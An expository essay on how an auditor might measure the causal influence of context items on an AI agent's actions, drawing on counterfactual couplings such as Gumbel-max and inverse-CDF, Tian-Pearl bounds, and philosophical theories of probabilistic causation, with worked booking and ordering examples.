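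A model that judges equivalence can split one meaning into two groups or merge two meanings into one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found language-model judges about 94% accurate on short factual questions, with most errors coming from putting wordy refusals in separate groups. Other tools do much worse. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested several on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. A general-purpose sentence encoder gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. Entailment models gave only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers when one was much longer than the other, such as a three-word reply naming Paris and a full sentence naming it as the French capital.

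Both errors can distort measured influence. A sentence encoder might treat "Book courier A" and "Book courier B" as the same action because they differ by one letter, which would hide a real effect. If the judge counts long and short versions of the same answer as different actions, an item that only makes the agent wordier will appear to change what it does.

A partition also requires transitivity: if x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x must be equivalent to z. A judge that treats collection times within half an hour of each other as equivalent will match 9:00 with 9:20 and 9:20 with 9:40, but not 9:00 with 9:40. Suppose the probabilities of the three times are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 with some item in the context, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 without it. If we group the times by comparing each one with a group's first member, the item's measured effect depends on the order in which we read the outputs.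 Starting at 9:00 puts 9:20 in that group and leaves 9:40 on its own, so the effect is zero. Starting at 9:40 puts 9:20 in that group instead, and the effect is 0.4.

*Semantic Uncertainty* notes that its equivalence relation is not strictly transitive, so the groups are not unique, but reports no noticeable problem in practice. It grouped answers to questions, which tend to fall into clear-cut groups. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses a looser test of similarity, does not assume transitivity, and compares every pair. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) gets probabilities of equivalence from several variants of a model and builds two partitions, a finer one from the lowest probabilities and a coarser one from the highest. An auditor could build two partitions in a similar way and report the effect under each. By the merging result, the effect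 can't be larger under the coarser partition.

### Fragile events

Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask what distinguishes one event from another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes David Lewis's theory, in which an event e depends causally on a separate event c if e would occur if c did, and would not occur if c didn't. To apply this to a booking, we have to know which details could have been different without making it a different booking.

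Jaegwon Kim treats an event as an object's having a property at a time, so a different object, property or time makes a different event. On his view, Caesar's death and Caesar's violent death are two events. Donald Davidson proposed that events are the same if they have the same causes and the same effects, which allowed him to say that Brutus's stabbing of Caesar and his killing of Caesar were the same event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) notes that this test is circular if causes and effects are themselves events, and that Davidson eventually gave it up. The test also would not help an auditor, who would need to know what caused two bookings before deciding whether they were the same action.

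Lewis (1986), in a postscript to his paper *Causation*, calls an event fragile if even a small change in when or how it happened would have made it a different event. Counting every token as essential makes the agent's action extremely fragile. Deleting almost any item, even an email's footer, will usually change the probability of the exact output a little, so nearly every item becomes a cause. (Theories that define a cause as something that raises an event's probability also depend on how finely we describe the event.)

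Lewis rejects extreme fragility because it counts too many things as causes. In his example, a man called Boddie eats a big dinner and then poisoned chocolates. The full stomach slows the poison and slightly alters the time and manner of his death. If the death is extremely fragile, then the dinner is one of its causes, which Lewis thinks is plainly wrong. Similarly, if one bullet more or less from a firing squad makes a different death, then a soldier who refused to shoot caused the death as much as those who fired.

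He doesn't offer a correct degree of fragility instead. If a singer has laryngitis, we can say the organisers should have postponed the performance, or that they should have cancelled it and scheduled another, and mean the same thing. Our standards are vague and change with the context, so a poisoner who is horrified by how long Boddie took to die might reasonably blame the dinner.

In *Causation as Influence* (2000), Lewis tries to avoid the question by considering a range of alterations of the effect, each described in full detail, without deciding which are the same event. One event influences another if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of the first would have led to differences in the second. Small differences still count, but we may neglect them, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust. For Harlow's email, an auditor would vary the price, the deadline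 and the sender, and record how the approval request changed each time.

This replaces a yes-or-no verdict with a degree, which suits the agent's case better than asking whether the request would have been "the same". But someone still has to decide which alterations are close enough and which differences are negligible, and Goh (2020) argues that the account does not capture degrees of causation properly. Lewis also confines it to deterministic laws, under which each altered email would lead to exactly one request, whereas an agent that samples its actions could respond to the same altered email in several ways.

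## One sampled action or the whole distribution

If we delete the review page and count three actions, as in the first courier table, we get exact probabilities for the contexts with and without the page. We still can't infer from them whether this run would have ended with courier A if the page had been absent.

Ten typical runs in each context show why. With the page, the agent books A in four runs, books B in four and asks in two. Without it, the agent books A in four, books B in two and asks in four. The policy fixes these totals. To say how a particular run would have gone without the page, we have to match it with a run that had no page, and the totals allow many ways of matching them. We could match all four runs that booked A with the page to runs that also booked A without it, or we could match all four to runs that did something else. A coupling is a matching of this kind that uses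 probabilities instead of counts.

### Writing the randomness into the model

One way to get a coupling is to build a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and a noise variable. For a single decision this means

a = f(c, u)

where c is the context, a is the action and u is noise, which has the same distribution in every context. Given the context and the noise, the action is no longer random. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use such models to ask whether a patient who died would have lived under a different treatment. The calculation, which goes back to Pearl, has three steps:

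1. Infer the noise. Given the real context and the action that the agent took, work out which values of u could have produced that action, and how likely each is.
2. Change the context from c to the baseline context c′.
3. Recompute the action as f(c′, u), using the noise inferred in step 1.

Usually many values of u fit the recorded action, so the answer is a probability.

The function f has to reproduce the policy in every context, but many functions do this, and two are common. One is inverse-CDF (cumulative distribution function) sampling. We put the actions in a fixed order and lay their probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. We draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and take the action whose stretch of the line contains u.

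The Gumbel-max trick uses a separate noise value for each action. We draw a number uₐ between 0 and 1 for action a, convert it to gₐ = −log(−log uₐ), which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and choose the action with the highest total of

log π(a | c) + gₐ

Each action then wins with exactly the probability that the policy gives it.

### Five answers about one booking

We can now calculate the chance that the agent would not have booked A without the page, given that it booked A with the page. For inverse-CDF sampling, we need the stretch of the line assigned to each action.

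| Order of actions | With the review page | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, ask | A 0–0.4, B 0.4–0.8, ask 0.8–1 | A 0–0.4, B 0.4–0.6, ask 0.6–1 |
| B, A, ask | B 0–0.4, A 0.4–0.8, ask 0.8–1 | B 0–0.2, A 0.2–0.6, ask 0.6–1 |

With the order A, B, ask, the booking means that u was below 0.4. Any u in that range also gives A without the page, so the chance of a different action is 0. With the order B, A, ask, the booking means that u was between 0.4 and 0.8. Without the page, the lower half of that range gives A and the upper half gives "ask", so the chance is 1/2.

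Gumbel-max depends only on the ratios of the probabilities. With A's weight set to 1, B has a weight of 1 with the page and ½ without it, and asking has ½ with the page and 1 without it. The same noise selects A in both contexts when A beats each rival at the larger of that rival's two weights, which is 1 for both rivals. This is equivalent to A winning one draw among three equally weighted options, which has probability 1/3. A wins with the page with probability 0.4, so given that it did, the probability that it would also win without the page is (1/3)/0.4 = 5/6. The chance that the agent would not have booked A without the page is therefore 1/6.

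If we run the agent again without the page, the new draw is independent of the old one, and the chance of a different action is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Finally, we can choose a coupling that makes the actions always differ: we match every booking of A with a run that asks, every booking of B with a run that books A, and every run that asks with one that books B. These pairs have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which fits both policies, and the chance of a different action is 1.

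Before we know what the agent drew, we can also ask how likely the two actions are to differ. In any coupling, the probability that both draws are action a can't exceed the smaller of P(a) and Q(a). The draws therefore agree with probability at most 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8 and differ with probability at least 0.2, which is the total variation distance between P and Q. In general, the smaller probabilities sum to 1 − TV(P, Q), so the draws differ with probability at least TV(P, Q), and some coupling achieves this minimum. The maximum probability that they differ is 1 whenever P(a) + Q(a) ≤ 1 for every action a.

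| Coupling | Chance of no booking of A, given that the agent booked A | Chance that the two actions differ |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse CDF, order A, B, ask | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gumbel-max | 1/6 | 0.27 |
| Inverse CDF, order B, A, ask | 1/2 | 0.4 |
| Fresh independent draw | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Chosen to disagree | 1 | 1 |

So a total variation distance of 0.2 between the two policies means that the page changed the action in at least 20% of runs, not exactly 20%.

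### Why experiments can't choose between them

All five couplings are consistent with anything we could learn by running the agent in either context, however many times we ran it. Oberst and Sontag give an example in which a treatment leads to four possible outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an alternative treatment leads to the same outcomes with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A patient receives the original treatment and has outcome 2. Under inverse-CDF sampling in numerical order, u was between 0.25 and 0.5, which corresponds to outcome 3 under the alternative treatment. If we swap outcomes 3 and 4 in the order, the same interval corresponds to outcome 4. We couldn't distinguish the two models by running trials, because both give the same outcome probabilities under each treatment.

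Oberst and Sontag consider the first of these answers unreasonable. The alternative treatment makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, so why would it have moved this patient from 2 to 3? They propose a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude such cases. If p and p′ are the probabilities before and after the change, and we observed outcome i, then the counterfactual outcome can be a different outcome j only if

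p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

In the example, these ratios are 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the patient could have moved to outcome 4 but not to outcome 3. Gumbel-max provably always satisfies the condition. With only two outcomes, the condition implies monotonicity, a standard assumption in epidemiology that a change which makes an outcome more likely on average never prevents it in any individual case.

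Stability doesn't determine a single answer in the courier case. When we remove the page, the ratios are 1 for A, ½ for B and 2 for asking. Under stability, a run that booked A could therefore have ended with a question to the user, but not with a booking of B. This excludes the fresh draw, which gives B a chance of 0.2. Runs that asked with the page must still ask without it, and they account for 0.2 of the 0.4 probability of asking. The other 0.2 can come from runs that booked B, from runs that booked A, or from a mixture. The share of A runs that would have asked instead is 0 if the other 0.2 all comes from B runs, and 0.2/0.4 = 1/2 if it all comes from A runs. Every value in between also satisfies stability.

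Gumbel-max gives 1/6, a value within this range that depends on how we group the outcomes. If we merge B and "ask" into "anything else" before adding the noise, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6 in both contexts. The same noise then always gives the same result in both contexts, so the answer drops to 0. An auditor who reports a Gumbel-max counterfactual should therefore say which actions had their own noise.

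### Two versions for language models

A language model samples tokens, so its noise has to be attached to them. Chatzi and colleagues replace the model's usual sampler with a Gumbel-max sampler and store the state of the random number generator at every token. To produce a counterfactual, they alter the text and use the stored states to regenerate the same noise at each position. They therefore don't have to infer the noise, and each altered text has exactly one continuation.

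In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a golden island. With her name changed to Maeve and the sampling noise kept the same, the story matched the original for several sentences. Maeve then reunited with a lost sailor, whereas the original ended in regret. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words of the story.

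They also tested this on answers to 2,000 questions, using two small open-weight models. In each answer they replaced one token, once in the first half and once in the second, and regenerated the rest. Continuations that reused the old noise were closer to the original wording than those with new noise. Inverse-CDF sampling, which they tried on one of the models, had the same effect, but weaker. A coupling that favours the original token should behave this way, so the result can't show that the counterfactuals are correct. The guarantee of stability also doesn't hold under top-k and top-p sampling, two common settings that remove unlikely tokens before the draw. In practice, the continuations were still closer to the original under these settings.

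Most logs don't record the noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, infer it from the finished text. At each position, they sample the winning token's total (its score plus noise), then sample the other tokens' totals, constrained to fall below it. They subtract the model's scores from these totals to get the noise. Repeating this gives a range of counterfactual texts for one original.

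They used the method to study changes to the model itself. One edit to GPT2-XL was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They took 75 sentences that the unedited model had written about the Louvre in Paris and generated their counterfactuals. Only 54.6% of the counterfactuals put the museum in Rome, and some changed unrelated details, such as naming a pope as the museum's founder.

Ravfogel and colleagues offer a reason for choosing Gumbel noise, based on a classic theorem about models of human choice. If a model chooses among more than two options by adding independent, identically distributed noise to a fixed score for each option and taking the highest total, and the resulting probabilities follow the softmax formula, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities, then the noise must be Gumbel. This makes the coupling unique within this class of models, but inverse-CDF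 sampling is outside the class because it uses a single noise value for all the options. They justify the restriction mainly by precedent, noting that choice theorists have long used models of this form, and acknowledge that other stable mechanisms exist.

### The real sampler has a real seed

The agent ran on a computer whose pseudo-random number generator started from some seed. If we knew the seed and the sampling code, we could change the context and see what the program does. It may therefore seem that we don't need to assume anything about the noise.

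*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes a typical implementation in which the generator produces a number between 0 and 1 and the sampler applies the inverse-CDF method to a fixed list of tokens. Knowing that number gives a definite answer, because the chance that the action would have been different is then either 0 or 1.

Suppose each of the three courier actions is a single token and the generator returned 0.7. If the vocabulary lists them in the order B, A, ask, the agent books A with the page and asks without it, so the page made the difference. If the order is ask, B, A, the stretch for A is 0.6–1 in both contexts, so the agent books A with or without the page. The policy, the random number and the recorded action are the same under both orderings, and the order of the vocabulary has no bearing on what the agent tends to do.

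Beckers raises a similar objection about the seed. If the program takes its seed from the clock, then asking what the agent would have done with a different prompt on Tuesday can have a different answer from asking what it would have done with that prompt on Wednesday. A change in the number of tokens also shifts the random numbers, as in the example of the favourite colour. (The same seed may not even reproduce the original run, because of small numerical differences between executions.)

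An engineer trying to reproduce a fault may want this answer, but it depends on the order of the vocabulary, so it doesn't much help someone deciding whether the review page was responsible for the booking.

### Doing without the noise

Beckers's own proposal is to stop treating the model as a deterministic function with hidden noise. Users and developers understand a language model as a set of probabilities, and they would not normally say that a new random number generator had given them a different model. On this view the draw is a basic chance event. All that the recorded run tells us is that this context produced this output. Every generated token depends on the whole prompt, so once the prompt changes, the recorded draws carry no information about the new ones. The counterfactual distribution is then simply the policy in the altered context:

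P(counterfactual output is y′ | prompt was x, output was y, prompt is changed to x′) = P(y′ | x′)

For the courier booking this gives 0.6, the same as a fresh draw. Anyone who can run the model can estimate it without access to the sampler.

The proposal matches how people use these systems and avoids arbitrary choices about noise, but it can make irrelevant changes look influential. Beckers gives the example of a model that picks one of 1,000 values with equal probability in each of two contexts. Under stability, changing the context would certainly have left the value the same, whereas under Beckers's semantics the value would have been different with probability 0.999. Likewise, deleting an email footer that has no effect on the policy would have prevented the booking of A with probability 0.6, the same as deleting the review page. If we delete nothing, the agent books A with certainty.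 So an auditor can't take 0.6 as evidence that the page influenced the booking. It measures how variable the agent is without the page, and to learn what the page contributed we have to go back to comparing the policies with and without it.

Beckers regards stability as an optional bias that suits some purposes, and shows how to add it without a noise variable. We discard the actions that stability excludes and rescale the probabilities of the others. For the booking, this leaves A and "ask" with equal probabilities, so the answer is 1/2. Beckers argues that this is cleaner than Gumbel-max, which introduces preferences that stability doesn't require. In one example with three outcomes, Gumbel-max raises the probability of one outcome from 0.6, its ordinary value in the altered context, to 0.65, although stability doesn't call for any adjustment.

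However, the rescaled probabilities don't form a coupling. If we apply the rule to each action the agent might have drawn with the page and average the results, we get 0.36 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.56 for asking, but the agent's actual probabilities without the page are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Per-run answers calculated this way would therefore not average to the effect we can measure.

Philip Dawid made a broader case against counterfactuals about individual units in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000). Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so no data can test an assumption about how the two outcomes are paired, even when the conclusions depend on it. Deciding whether to give the treatment doesn't require that assumption, because the two distributions of outcomes are enough. Dawid accepted that counterfactuals matter when we ask what caused an outcome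 that has already occurred, but warned that the answer may stay ambiguous even with unlimited data.

In these terms, a runtime gate corresponds to the person deciding on a treatment, and an auditor is asking the question that may have no unambiguous answer. Unlike with a patient, we can run an agent in both contexts on the same noise and observe both outcomes, using a sampler like the one Chatzi and colleagues built. The program then determines how outcomes are paired, but an engineer chose that pairing and could have chosen another without changing the agent's policy.

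### What the two probabilities do settle

Even without a coupling, the two probabilities limit the possible answers. Let p be the probability of the recorded action in the real context and q its probability in the baseline context. The chance that the action would not have occurred in the baseline context, given that it did occur, is known as the probability of necessity (PN). The two draws can both be the recorded action with a probability of at most the smaller of p and q, and at least p + q − 1. Dividing by p and subtracting from 1 gives

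max(0, 1 − q/p) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p)

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published these bounds in 2000, along with versions for observational data. The simple form applies here because the sampler's noise does not depend on the context.

| Recorded action and change | p | q | Range for PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book A, review page deleted | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 to 1 |
| Book B, review page deleted | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 to 1 |
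| Request approval, mail call and Harlow's email deleted | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.89 to 1 |
| Request approval, deadline warning removed | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| Request approval, another supplier's email instead | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 to 0.11 |

The bounds are uninformative for the booking of A but quite informative for the approval request. Under any coupling, the agent would probably not have made that request without Harlow's email, and would probably still have made it without the deadline warning. The bounds are never more than (1 − p)/p apart, so the choice of coupling hardly matters for an action the agent was almost certain to take, and it matters most when the agent was choosing among several likely actions.

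Beckers constructs a model with two outputs in which the answer can be either 0 or 1, and concludes that such counterfactuals are entirely unbounded. This is true of the example, but it can happen only when q is at least p and p + q is at most 1. As the approval request shows, many cases have tighter bounds.

If we also assume monotonicity, the probability of necessity equals the lower bound. Oberst and Sontag describe that assumption as plausible but untestable. It could easily fail for an agent. A forceful deadline warning might make approval requests more common overall but, on some draws, lead the agent to ask whether the email is a scam instead of requesting approval.

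### Runs of many steps

For a whole run, the investigator also needs a noise model for the tool results. If the agent would have searched for another courier, the investigator needs to know what the website would have returned, even though that search never happened.

Oberst and Sontag tested their method on simulated sepsis patients. They learned a treatment policy from 1,000 simulated records that omitted glucose levels and diabetes, then used Gumbel-max noise to generate what would have happened to each patient under that policy. About 10% of the patients died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the learned policy. In the case they examined, that policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The learned policy was actually worse than the one that produced the records. The counterfactuals were wrong, but they were useful for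 finding cases where a doctor reading the chart could see what was wrong with the policy. An auditor could similarly use counterfactual runs of an agent to decide which logs to read.

Over many steps, the recorded run can also stop influencing the counterfactual. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, study this in models where each state depends only on the previous state and action. In a Gumbel-max model of this kind, every possible next state has its own noise, and the recorded next state gives us information only about the noise of states that could have occurred at that point. They prove that if the states reachable from the counterfactual position don't overlap with those reachable from the recorded one, the counterfactual probabilities equal the ordinary ones, so from then on the counterfactual is a fresh simulation, even though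 it looks like an account of this particular run.

Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict the search to counterfactual paths that can regain some overlap with the record within k steps. This restriction can exclude every path with a better outcome. In one test, a simulated agent on a four-by-four grid had moved into a dangerous square. With k up to 6, they found no path with a better outcome, because every path that stayed close enough to the record led back to that square. With k of 7 or more, the agent could reach its goal.

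For a language-model agent, how soon this happens depends on what we attach the noise to. If we attach it to states, and a state is the agent's whole context, two runs that have diverged can never reach the same state again, because each context contains its own history. The overlap disappears immediately, and we get Beckers's fresh draw again. If we attach the noise to tokens, the two runs always share a vocabulary, so the record affects the counterfactual indefinitely. But it may do so only by favouring the same token in a situation where that token means something else, as with option 2 for the bear and the lion.

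Bounds that hold for any choice of noise become wider with every step. Suppose each recorded action has probability 0.9 both before and after an item is deleted, as long as the run has matched the record so far. At a single step, the chance that the agent would have repeated its action is between 8/9 and 1. If the noise at different steps is independent, the chance that it would have repeated the whole run of n steps is between (8/9)ⁿ and 1. The lower bound is 0.55 for five steps, 0.31 for ten and 0.09 for twenty. Bounds on how far the item can shift the distribution over whole runs need no coupling, but they describe the agent's tendencies rather than the recorded run.

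## Raising an action's probability and causing it

An auditor who can't establish what a particular run would have done might instead say that an item influenced an action if it made the action more probable. This simpler test needs no coupling, because it uses only the probabilities of the action with and without the item. Philosophers have studied the same idea as a theory of causation and found two kinds of counterexample: causes that lower the probability of their effects, and events that raise the probability of outcomes they don't cause.

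### Causes as probability-raisers

Smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives this as a reason to define causes by what they make likely instead of by what always follows them. In the simplest version, C causes E if

P(E | C) > P(E | not C)

A falling barometer raises the probability of a storm without causing it. Patrick Suppes's 1970 theory therefore adds two conditions for C to be a cause of E. C must come before E, and there must be no event B, at or before the time of C, that makes C irrelevant, so that P(E | B and C) = P(E | B). A drop in air pressure is such an event, because once we know about it, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability of a storm.

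David Lewis compared an event's chances in different possible situations instead of comparing conditional probabilities. On his account, E depends causally on C if both events happened and, without C, the chance of E at the time of C would have been much lower. C causes E if a chain of such dependences leads from C to E.

We can make Lewis's comparison directly for an agent. The chance of an action is its probability under the policy in the recorded context, and running the model on a baseline context shows what that chance would have been. A leave-one-out score is positive exactly when the item raised the probability of the recorded action.

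### Causing without raising

Hitchcock's *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?* retells the best-known counterexample, which is Deborah Rosen's. A golfer slices her drive well to the right of the hole, which makes a hole-in-one less likely, but the ball bounces off a tree at just the right angle and lands in the cup. The slice caused the hole-in-one although it lowered the chance of one.

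Hitchcock's reply is contrastive, like Schaffer's account of causation. The slice lowered the ball's chance of going in compared with a clean hit, so on that comparison the ball went in despite the slice. It also raised the chance compared with not swinging at all, and on that comparison the ball went in because of the slice.

An agent can produce a similar case. Suppose an accountancy firm's agent needs a missing invoice from a client, and a memo in its context forbids emailing this client and requires using a web portal instead. The agent emails the client with probability 0.5 without the memo and 0.2 with it. In this run, it emails the client, cites the memo and asks for an exemption. Most people who read that email would say the memo prompted it, even though the memo made an email less likely.

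Changing the alternative helps less here than in the golf example. If a stricter memo would have cut the email's probability to 0.02, the real memo raised it compared with that one. But people who say the memo prompted the email are presumably comparing it with no memo, and in that comparison the memo lowered the probability by 0.3.

We could also drop the requirement that an influence raise the action's probability, and count any change in probability as influence. Weinberger notes in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* that recent graphical theories of causation leave raising and lowering out of the causal relation. Total variation distance also ignores the direction of the change. The memo would then count as an influence, but equally so in a run where the agent disregarded it and sent an ordinary email. We would say that the agent sent that email despite the memo. The probabilities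 of emailing are the same in both runs, so they can't explain why we describe the runs differently. *Causal Factors, Inference and Explanation* makes the general point that examples with identical probabilities can differ in what caused what.

### Raising without causing

*Overlappings* (Schaffer, 2000) illustrates the opposite failure with a fairy tale. Merlin casts a spell with a 0.5 chance of turning the king and the prince into frogs. Morgana independently casts one with a 0.5 chance of turning the prince and the queen into frogs. The king and the prince become frogs, and the queen doesn't. Morgana's spell raised the prince's chance of becoming a frog from 0.5 to 0.75, but it didn't cause him to become one, since it would have changed the queen too if it had worked.

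Schaffer gives an example from physics with the same structure. A box contains one atom of uranium-238 and one of radium-226, either of which may decay and emit an alpha particle. Later the box contains an alpha particle, an atom of thorium-234 and the radium atom. Uranium turns into thorium when it decays, so the particle came from the uranium, even though the radium had also made an alpha particle more likely.

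Suppose an agent has a stored note to reorder paper when stocks are low and then update the stock list. A colleague, Mara, also sends a message asking for paper and for a reply once the order is placed. With these invented probabilities, the note and the message work like the two spells.

| What the agent does | Note and message | Note only | Message only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders paper and updates the list | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
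| Orders paper and replies to Mara | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Orders paper and does both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Does none of these | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In this run, the context contains both Mara's message and the note. The agent orders paper, updates the list and sends Mara nothing. Her message raised the probability of an order from 0.5 to 0.75, but the note seems to have prompted this order.

### Fixed backgrounds and finer descriptions

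A standard repair is to compare probabilities only among cases that share the relevant background factors. This solves the barometer case but not the cases of the memo and Mara's message, because deleting one item from a recorded context already keeps the rest fixed.

Another repair is to describe the effect more precisely. Hitchcock imagines a man who smokes, spends a lot of time in the sun and develops skin cancer. Smoking raised his chance of getting some form of cancer but not his chance of getting skin cancer, so we don't say it caused his illness.

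Describing the email more precisely solves the memo case. Suppose the 0.2 probability of an email with the memo is made up of 0.15 for ordinary emails and 0.05 for exemption requests. Without the memo, the agent has nothing to be exempted from, so the probability of an exemption request is zero. The memo made an email less likely but made the kind the agent sent more likely. To find this out, an auditor needs the email's text and a rule for sorting sampled emails into the two kinds, and that rule faces all the difficulties of deciding which actions count as the same.

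This treatment doesn't work for the paper order. The agent may make exactly the same tool call whichever item prompted it, so examining the order more closely doesn't show which item did. Mara's message does lower the probability of a description that includes the other actions, "order and update, with no reply", from 0.5 to 0.25. But an auditor who has to explain a purchase is asking what caused the purchase, not the whole set of actions. Schaffer likewise treats the prince's transformation as a separate event.

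Describing an effect more precisely can also rule out genuine causes. In another of Schaffer's examples, someone bets that a die will land on 1, 2 or 3, and secretly supplies a die with the faces 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6. It lands on 1 and the cheat wins. The trick die raised the chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3, and we would naturally say that it caused the win. But the chance of a 1 was 1/6 with either die, so if the effect is described as landing on 1, the trick die made no difference.

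### Following the process

To tell whether an action caused an effect, perhaps we should look at how the effect came about. Hitchcock describes two gunmen who fire independently at a vase, each with a 0.5 chance of hitting it. The second gunman's shot raises the chance that the vase will break from 0.5 to 0.75, but only the first gunman's bullet hits it.

But light and sound from the second gunman also reached the vase. To explain why they don't count, we would have to say which processes can make a difference to the vase, and Hitchcock thinks we would need probabilities or counterfactuals again to do that. Some causes also have no suitable process connecting them to their effects. A bodyguard who steps in front of a bullet causes the target to survive, although nothing relevant passes from her to the target.

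This repair is even harder to apply to language models. The network can use the entire context for every token it generates, so both the note and Mara's message feed into the computation. At most, a transcript could show intermediate text, such as a plan that mentions the note or a quantity of paper that appears only in the note.

Lewis's chains use intermediate steps of this kind. If the agent wrote a plan to ask for an exemption and then sent the email, the memo raised the probability of the plan from 0 to 0.05. The plan raised the probability of an email from about 0.16 (its value when the agent has the memo but makes no such plan) to nearly 1. This chain makes the memo a cause. But Schaffer points out that chains only add causes, so they can't rule out Mara's message. Chains also require an intermediate step, and the agent might have gone straight to the email. The memo would then be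 a direct cause that doesn't raise the probability of its effect. Glynn (2011), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation*, objects that earlier repairs worked partly by excluding such causes.

Ned Hall has suggested comparing the probabilities just before the effect instead of at the time of the cause. If the second bullet is already off course by then, the chance that the vase will break is the same as if the second gunman had never fired. Suppose the agent writes "stocks are low, so reorder" just before it orders the paper, and this raises the probability of an order to 0.98. An auditor could keep that sentence, delete Mara's message, and find the probability still at 0.98. But deleting the note and keeping the sentence might also give 0.98, in which case neither item counts as a cause under this test.

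That test also differs from Hall's, which depends on how probable the order would have been at that moment if the message had never arrived. Without the message, the agent might not have written the sentence. In the vase example, we assume that the second gunman doesn't affect the first bullet. But the agent had both items in its context before it wrote anything, so we can't assume that the sentence was independent of the message. We again need a coupling to say whether this run would still have contained the sentence.

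*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) defines causes directly on a recorded history of actions. This requires a formal theory of when each action is possible and what it changes, and nobody has such a theory for how a language model responds to text.

### Holding some steps at their actual values

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl designed their definition of causation for processes without chance. It requires the effect to depend on the cause when suitable other variables are held fixed, possibly at values they didn't actually have. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, also holds selected variables fixed, but requires the cause to raise the probability of the effect instead. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, use a modified version of the Halpern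 and Pearl definition that allows only actual values, so that A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A, given some fact that actually held.

In his example, the mafia boss Corleone orders Sonny to kill a police chief, and a rival, Barzini, gives the same order to Turk. Sonny will shoot with probability 0.9 and hit with probability 0.5. Turk gets a chance only if Sonny doesn't shoot, and then shoots with probability 0.9 and hits with probability 0.9. Sonny kills the chief. Corleone's order caused the death, but it lowered the chance of it:

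- With the order: 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.531
- Without the order: 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81

If we now hold fixed that Turk didn't shoot, the chance of death is 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45 with the order and approximately zero without it, so the order raises the probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of Fenton-Glynn's definition, which uses only actual values for the variables held fixed. We represent the possible cause, the effect and the other relevant events by variables. Then X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if we can divide the other variables into two groups, W and Z, such that for every subset U of Z (including the empty one)

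P(y | do(x, w, u)) > P(y | do(x′, w))

Here w and u are the actual values of W and U, and x′ is the alternative to x. The variables in W stay at their actual values on both sides. The variables in Z are steps through which the cause may have worked. Fixing any of them at their actual values must still leave the effect more probable than it would have been without the cause.

For the memo, we can add a variable for whether the agent planned an ordinary email. It didn't, so we put this variable in W and hold it at that value. The probability of an email is then about 0.05 with the memo and zero without it, so the memo counts as a cause.

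To model the paper order, we need two extra variables, one for whether the agent took up the note's task and one for whether it took up Mara's. It took up only the note's. If we hold that fact fixed, the probability of an order is 1 with or without her message. If we leave open whether the agent took up the note's task but hold fixed that it didn't take up Mara's, the probability is 0.5 with or without her message. The message therefore doesn't count as a cause of the order, however we divide the variables.

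The definition gives the intuitive answer in both cases only because we chose suitable variables. It would no longer count the memo as a cause if we used only the memo and the email, and it would count the message as a cause if we used only the note, the message and the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same dependence in an example where two children throw rocks at a bottle. The definition wrongly counts the throw that missed as a cause unless the model includes variables for whether each rock hit.

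In a transcript, these variables would have to correspond to separate steps that an auditor can read and alter, such as a written plan. If the agent makes its tool call immediately, "took up the note's task" is our interpretation of the action and may not correspond to any earlier event. The strict inequality also means that a tiny difference could make Mara's message a cause, since even with the plan held fixed, the message might raise the probability of an order from 0.981 to 0.983. An auditor would have to decide how large a difference matters, as Lewis did by requiring the chance to be "much" lower. *Actual Causation by Probabilistic Active Paths* (2022) proposes a rival extension that sets variables to probability distributions instead of single values, but it would still need variables for the agent's intermediate steps.

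### Stated reasons

The agent's own explanation doesn't settle the matter, because its value as evidence depends on how such explanations relate to causes. Schaffer describes a husband who kills his terminally ill and heavily insured wife with tears in his eyes. A jury that believes mercy killers always cry and greedy killers always smile may conclude that he acted from love. The tears are good evidence for that only if the jury is right about how tears relate to motives.

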